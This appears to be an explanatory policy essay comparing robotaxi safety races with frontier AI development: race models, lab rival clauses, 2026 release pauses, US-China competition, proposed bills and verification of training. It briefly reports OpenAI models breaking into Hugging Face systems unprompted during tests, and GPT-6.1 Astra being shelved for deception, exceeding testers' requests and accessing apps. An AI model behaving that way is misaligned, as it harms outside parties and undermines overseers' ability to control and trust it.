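If each release carries a separate risk of a shared catastrophe, a company can reduce the total risk by holding back, even if its rival goes ahead. For example, two releases that each carry a separate 5% risk have a combined risk of 9.75%, and one company can nearly halve it by not releasing. The argument that competition rules out waiting assumes that the company's own release adds little risk once its rival has released an equally dangerous system. In that case, waiting would give up the benefits of release without avoiding the danger, because the company would suffer from a catastrophe even if its rival caused it.

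Most of the damage from a robotaxi crash falls on the company that caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of this kind, in which unsafe developers move faster but carry the risk themselves. Whether hurrying is worth the risk depends heavily on the length of the race. Suppose hurrying makes a company 50% faster but gives it a 20% chance each year of an accident that closes it. In a ten-year race, it would need six years and eight months to finish and would have only a 23% chance of lasting that long. If it is hurrying to release a model in 40 days instead of 60, it has a 98% chance of lasting until the release. The risk adds up if it hurries every release, but it may have taken its rivals' customers by then.

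### When companies can cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help competing companies all choose to be careful. The last two columns of the table show how these conditions apply to the two industries.

| Condition | Meaning | Robotaxis | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | Partly met: permits and crash reports show some of what rivals do | Weak: outsiders see little of training or internal use |
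| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all are careful | Public confidence in driverless cars | Public confidence, and time for safety research |
| Low exposure | A company that is careful alone loses little | Mostly met for Waymo, which had Alphabet's money | Weak for labs that depend on revenue growth |
| Low advantage | A company that hurries alone gains little | Mostly met: a new fleet grows slowly | Weak: a new model can reach customers everywhere in a day |
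| Shared downside | All lose a lot if all hurry | Limited: a crash mainly hurts one company | Strong for the worst risks |

A small example shows how the conditions depend on each other. Two companies each get 8 if both are careful and 3 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it gets 10 and the careful one gets 0. Hurrying is then the better choice whatever the other company does, so trust doesn't help. Now suppose that liability law cuts the lone hurrier's payoff to 7, and loyal customers raise the careful company's to 2. If p is the chance that the other company will be careful, being careful pays when:

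8p + 2(1 − p) > 7p + 3(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 50%. Trust can now settle the matter, because hurrying alone has become less attractive.

Askell and colleagues want companies to correct mistaken beliefs that make cooperation harder, such as the belief that their interests conflict more than they do. They think a shared downside helps companies cooperate, whereas *Strategic Preemption* finds that the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't stop the race. Both can be right, because that risk gives every company a reason to want an agreement but much less reason to slow down without one.

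### What happened to Uber and Cruise

Uber was well behind Waymo in early 2018. The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles without a human stepping in, while Waymo's averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that could hardly explain a more than 400-fold gap. Uber had also recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

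On March 18, 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture.

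After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Arizona operation, cutting about 300 jobs. Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund still invested $1 billion in the self-driving unit in April 2019, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. But in December 2020 Uber handed the unit to a smaller company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash was not the only reason Uber gave up the unit, because the pandemic had badly damaged its main business by then.

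Cruise came much closer to winning. In June 2022, it got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, 14 months before Waymo did. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and in 2023 Cruise was preparing to enter one city after another. In August 2023, a week after California allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

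On October 2 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had played video of the crash in meetings with officials without mentioning the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted the video. The DMV said it had not seen the dragging at its first meeting with Cruise. On October 24 it suspended the company's driverless permits, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service in every city.

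Cruise's chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it since 2016. The loss of permits and trust did far more damage to Cruise than its fines, which came to about $2.1 million, including $500,000 in a federal criminal case over a false crash report.

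### The pressure on Waymo

Waymo was also under pressure to speed up. In 2018 it arranged to buy up to 82,000 cars from Chrysler and Jaguar and promised a commercial driverless service by the end of the year. It launched a paid service by the deadline, but the cars still had safety drivers. In September 2019, Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value from $175 billion to $105 billion, partly because of the delays. Waymo had no traded shares, so the lower estimate cost it no cash, but a similar cut would have hurt a start-up trying to raise money that month.

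Cruise's 14-month lead in San Francisco did Waymo little lasting harm. A few hundred cars couldn't serve a whole city, and a passenger could switch to Waymo by downloading its app. Robotaxis had no equivalent of the race model's finishing line, after which the second company gets nothing.

### Did the market reward the safer company?

Cruise is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety helped Waymo succeed. It had a rich owner, working cars and a lead in an important city, but lost all its driverless service within a month of one crash.

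Two other companies fit this pattern less well. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, was cautious and had no comparable scandal, but its owners still closed it in October 2022 because they did not expect to make money from driverless cars soon enough. Tesla remained one of the world's most valuable carmakers despite the deaths in which Autopilot was a factor. It could argue that responsibility lay with its drivers, who were supposed to be supervising.

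A regulator also did more than customers to stop Cruise. Cruise needed a permit, which the DMV suspended, and General Motors gave up only after more than a year of paying for a company that could no longer do its main business. So the evidence supports a narrower claim that the safer company does better when an outsider can trace a harm to one company and take away its right to operate.

Much of the harm from AI fails the first part of that test. If a chatbot's bad medical advice leads someone to delay treatment, the doctor may never learn that a chatbot was involved. If criminals use three models to plan a fraud, no single developer is clearly responsible. A lab that causes such harm may pay almost nothing for it while keeping all the revenue from releasing early.

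Some AI harm is easy to trace, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The company responsible was known, as in Tempe. Uber had kept its test cars off public roads for nine months after that crash, but OpenAI had no operating permit to lose and launched a new flagship model on September 3.

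### Clauses about rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written competition into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the case in which another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards than OpenAI's. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It may do so only if it:

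- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it would not fully prevent one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 5. OpenAI could drop to 6. If the rival then dropped to 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be the more careful of the two. The first condition should stop this, but only if OpenAI compares the risk with what it was before either company weakened its safeguards. If it compares the risk only with what it was before the latest cut, every cut may look harmless. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which each team repeatedly reduces its precautions a little in response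 to the others.

The clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers. OpenAI was still using that framework in September 2026, though it had announced in August that a revision would follow.

Anthropic's rules have changed more. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version extended this exception to cover ordinary competitors. If another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

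The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the general promise to stop unilaterally. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now commits to delaying development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead.

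That is close to the race model's prediction that a leader whose rivals know its position will be as careful as its lead allows. But the commitment may have little effect, because if the lead changes every 53 days, Anthropic would rarely be far enough ahead to wait longer than two months.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was more cautious than its rival clause suggests. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. As of August 18, it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the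 work being monitored, an example of safety measures slowing development.

OpenAI was also under political pressure. TechSpot noted that just over a week before the company announced its slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned that the Senate would act against AI companies that did not slow down. The two-week pause may have come before his warning, but OpenAI had a political reason to publicise the pause.

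Despite the pause, OpenAI's customers waited no longer than usual for its next flagship model. On August 7, OpenAI decided that the model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1, and GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. That was 56 days after the previous flagship, compared with OpenAI's average of 68 for the year. OpenAI might have released it even sooner without the pause.

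Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a stronger step, because the model was almost ready to sell. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 and confirmed on September 28 that it would not. The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what testers had asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. These faults affected the ability that OpenAI wanted to sell. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

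GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. Since GPT-6.1 could have launched on any day in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new flagship. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 during the gap. ChatGPT kept growing that autumn, so OpenAI didn't visibly lose users, though business customers may have moved some of their spending without closing their accounts.

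One day after the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses. The slowdown is real, but OpenAI's 75-day gap between flagships is shorter than the 84 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, when it had announced no such slowdown.

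OpenAI doesn't want to slow down alone indefinitely. Its global affairs chief promised in September that it would slow or stop when it could not make a system safe enough, but asked for shared standards on when every lab should do so (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports their argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open.

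OpenAI has also begun publishing a measure of how well its models predict text, so that labs can agree on when a model reaches a limit. In the race model, such openness makes a race more dangerous. But the model leaves out agreements, and companies can't keep an agreement to stop at a certain capability if nobody can tell who has reached it. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Publishing these figures makes sense if an agreement follows, but otherwise it may only intensify the race.

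### Weeks, months or years?

AI companies have waited much longer in the past.

| Delay | Length | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google shows its LaMDA chatbot but opens none to the public until Bard | 22 months | May 2021 to March 2023 |
| Anthropic keeps its first Claude for safety research | About a year | Spring 2022 to March 2023 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages | 9 months | February to November 2019 |
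| OpenAI tests GPT-4 | About 6 months | 2022 to 2023 |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos before releasing Fable 5 | 63 days | April to June 2026 |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra and releases GPT-6.2 instead | 17 to 47 days | October to November 2026 |
| OpenAI pauses some training | 2 weeks | Summer 2026 |

All the delays of six months or more began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google, whose parent company was funding Waymo's slow development at the time, opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Both companies had been willing to wait before there was a popular chatbot, but they stopped waiting soon after ChatGPT came out.

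Since then, the longest of these deliberate delays has been about two months. That doesn't prove a longer one would ruin a company. Meta went about a year without a new frontier model before Muse Spark and came back close to the leaders. But Meta had not paused out of caution, its advertising business covered its costs in the meantime, and it had few AI customers to lose.

Labs have therefore been able to delay releases by weeks despite competition, and could probably delay by a few months when they find a specific fault or have a clear lead. A company with large income from other businesses, such as Meta or Alphabet, may be able to wait a year. A lab that depends on AI revenue could probably delay for several years only if its rivals waited too.

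## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out a slower pace?

American labs could agree to slow down, or Congress could make them, but Chinese labs would be free to carry on. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later President Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

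### The argument from China

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI leadership as a key part of the US contest with China, and that he and his allies dismiss the safety worries as overblown or self-serving. On September 15 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs held accountable for what they build, but also thought it important to stay ahead. The policy predates this debate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it through a July 2025 action plan, a December 2025 executive order and proposals to Congress in March 2026.

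The best version of the argument starts from the premise that very capable AI is dangerous and also gives whichever country has it first a large military and economic advantage. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would reach the same capability some months later. The world would then get the same dangerous models after a short delay, from developers who answer to a different government. The United States would also lose its lead, which it could have used for extra testing just before the most dangerous models came out.

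The rivalry argument works only if Chinese labs are close behind and would keep going when the Americans stopped. Chinese experts reject the framing altogether. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), they told the state-run Global Times that Americans who want a slowdown and Americans who oppose one both aim to contain China. Qi reads Amodei's letter as an attempt to protect the American lead. The newspaper has an interest in that reading, but if it is right, even Amodei, a leading advocate of slowing down, accepts much of the rivalry argument.

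### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap roughly measures how far China is behind the frontier.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on many benchmarks. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

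Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer gap for cybersecurity. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the UK AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests of two slightly older Chinese models. *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

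| Estimate | Ability compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 on average since January |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public questions | 4 to 6 |
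| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private questions | 8 to 10 |

The last two lines suggest that public benchmarks overstate the ability of open-weight models. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model can then score well without the underlying ability. Raschka's three-month estimate may therefore be too short, though it is also the most recent.

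Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the gap also looks short compared with its own scores. The average gap on its capability index is 8 points, and the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched eight and a half months apart. The conversion from points to months is rough because scores jump when new models come out, but it puts the gap in general capability close to the one in cybersecurity.

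The estimates show no clear trend either. AISI's estimate of the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and then fell, while Epoch's general estimate rose from about 3 months in October 2025 to 4 in May 2026.

These comparisons would miss China's best model if it were closed, but it doesn't seem to have been in April 2026. Alibaba, which had offered an earlier Max model only through its own service, released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max on the same day as Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6. Qwen scored 150.2 on Epoch's index and Kimi scored 151.6.

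A model seven months behind can still do a lot of harm. Browser developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that restricting Anthropic's model no longer mattered much for this reason. But defenders can use a head start of a few months, as Anthropic's partners did when they found thousands of serious flaws.

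### Copying and hidden models

Chinese labs don't make all their progress independently. According to The Next Web, three US security agencies on September 8, 2026 accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

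The more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the weaker the argument from China becomes, because their progress would slow when American progress did. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let g be the gap in months, f the fraction of their normal pace at which American labs continue, and d the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying them. Each month, American labs make f months of progress. Chinese labs make 1 − d months of their own and get another d × f by copying. The gap shrinks by the difference, which is (1 − f) × (1 − d), so:

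months until China catches up = g / ((1 − f) × (1 − d))

| American slowdown | Share of Chinese progress from copying | Starting 3 months behind | Starting 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | None | 3 months | 7 months |
| Complete stop | Half | 6 months | 14 months |
| Half the normal pace | None | 6 months | 14 months |
| Half the normal pace | Half | 12 months | 28 months |

Nobody has measured the share that comes from copying, so "half" is only an illustration. The formula also makes a slowdown look more feasible than it is, since Chinese labs could keep learning from an existing American model until they matched it. Even so, the longest time in the table is about a fifth of Waymo's 11 years and 9 months. The United States couldn't keep its lead if it stopped developing AI for anywhere near as long as Waymo took, unless China slowed down too.

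Slower releases might lengthen the American lead for a while. A lab can keep using an unreleased model internally, and Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't query. All the estimates of that lead compare models that people outside the developer can test, so they omit those that American labs have finished but not released.

The effect could reverse later, because a withheld model earns nothing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that whether open models keep up in the long run depends more on economics than on ability. It also suggests that closed labs could gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from users. An American lab that withheld its models would give up both revenue and feedback, so competition with China is a much weaker argument against a release delay of months than against one of years.

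### The same argument about robotaxis

Waymo also cited competition with China when it asked Congress for national rules in February 2026. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that the United States was in a global race with Chinese companies over self-driving cars. Waymo and its allies want federal law to replace differing state requirements. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would let a manufacturer put up to 90,000 cars without standard controls on the road each year, up from 2,500, and would require a safety case. Depending on its final wording, a federal law could weaken the state powers under which California took Waymo off its freeways in November 2026.

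Senators at the hearing pointed out that Waymo's newest robotaxi came from Zeekr, a Chinese carmaker. Waymo replied that it installs the driving system itself in the United States. The senators' objection shows that the two countries' industries are harder to separate than the word "race" suggests, though it doesn't refute Peña.

Chinese companies are serious competitors. Baidu, the search company that runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025 and operations in 22 cities, some of them abroad. Waymo had reached 250,000 rides a week by April 2025, so it was probably still a little ahead that autumn. In November 2025, Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis, ran driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and planned to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of 2026. WeRide had nearly 750 robotaxis and was starting driverless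 commercial service in Abu Dhabi with Uber.

Waymo's slow years lost the United States some of its lead in self-driving cars. Baidu began its self-driving work in 2013, four years after Google. In August 2022 it won permission to charge for rides with no staff in the car, less than two years after Waymo opened such a service in Phoenix, so it had closed about half the gap. But Baidu also had better AI available when it started, and would probably have caught up somewhat even if Waymo had moved faster.

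Waymo was still first, and hurrying did not work for Uber or Cruise. If Waymo had copied them and had a similar crash, the United States might now have no large robotaxi company.

A country can also protect its own car market. A US rule from January 2025 bars Chinese-linked driving software from new connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year, so Apollo Go can't take over San Francisco if Waymo slows down, though it can win customers in Europe or the Gulf. A Chinese open-weight model, by contrast, can reach American users the day it comes out, and a ban would be hard to enforce against someone who has already downloaded it.

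Chinese regulators have been willing to slow companies down. Robotaxi operators need permits from each city, and in Beijing they moved the safety driver to the passenger seat before removing that person from the car. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed in Anhui province shortly after its driver-assistance system had been in control, and three people died. Within weeks the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous driving", to stop testing unfinished features on customers and to get approval for software updates that affect driving. These requirements restricted iterative deployment by Chinese carmakers while they were competing with Tesla.

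### Washington already delays some models

The Trump administration rejects a slowdown, but in an executive order of June 2, 2026, it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). A 30-day wait would use up a third of a three-month lead over China if all American research stopped during the assessment, but research continues.

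Ten days after the order, the government imposed the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do what had alarmed officials. So the government had kept an American model from its customers over an ability that a Chinese competitor's model already had. This illustrates the argument from China on a small scale, though 19 days was too short to change who was ahead.

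Later measures have been less dramatic. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a developer should expect to wait. In December six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

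### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed turning such checks into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

| Bill | What it would do to release timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would help check it. | Introduced |
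| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations would help evaluate models and the government could block dangerous ones, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. | Revised version, with no formal Republican partner |

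A licence under the MONITOR Act could delay each release by a day or a year, depending on how quickly the regulator worked. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A lab could still build and use stronger models internally while waiting for a licence, so the bill would slow customers' access more than research.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or the resources it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. These powers would slow development itself, so the argument about rivalry with China applies fully to them.

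Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic would each release about nine more flagship models in those 18 months if they released one every two months. The bills also expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but without a two-thirds majority in each they would need Trump's signature.

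The companies may resist as well. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But a draft bill that it circulated in Washington leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

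### Could the two states slow down together?

If China also slowed, the United States could wait much longer without falling behind. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported that after the meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

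The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but nothing announced so far would delay the release of a model. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had publicly made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

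China is also preparing its own rules. On November 3 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could slow Chinese labs without a treaty, but the announcement did not specify how strict they would be.

China has held back its own chatbots before. Baidu unveiled ERNIE Bot in March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out, and let selected users try it. New Chinese rules that August required a security assessment for public chatbots, and Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone only at the end of the month. That wait of five and a half months was longer than any deliberate delay by a leading American lab since ChatGPT, and China's government accepted it when Chinese companies were already behind. However, the government's main concern was political content, and Baidu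 could keep developing the model throughout. The episode shows that China will slow releases for reasons it cares about, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China would slow research.

### What each side could check

Each government would want proof that the other was keeping an agreement. This would be fairly easy to get for robotaxis, because anyone can count them from the roadside and passengers can see whether there is a safety driver. If Waymo returned driverless cars to California's freeways, other drivers would post videos within hours.

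A training run takes place inside a data centre. Satellites can photograph the building and its power supply, but the same chips can be used to train a new model one week and to run existing models for customers the next. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has, where they are and what they are being used for.

Even the first of those is difficult. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. If the leading maker of AI chips can lose track of some of its own products, a foreign inspector would probably miss some too.

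Checking what known chips are doing may be more practical. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's record of its training. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were working on a secret model, then by the rule of three, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of those working on the secret model. This method would not detect a secret run in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

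Releases are much easier to monitor than training, because a public launch has a date and anyone can test the model that day. The United States and China could agree that each new model must wait six months before release, and each would soon notice if the other's companies broke the rule in public. But a government that fears losing the lead cares more about what the other side has in its data centres, including models that only its army or intelligence services use. The SAFE AI Act would put American evaluators inside American labs, and China could do the same at home, but neither country would have much reason to trust the other's results.
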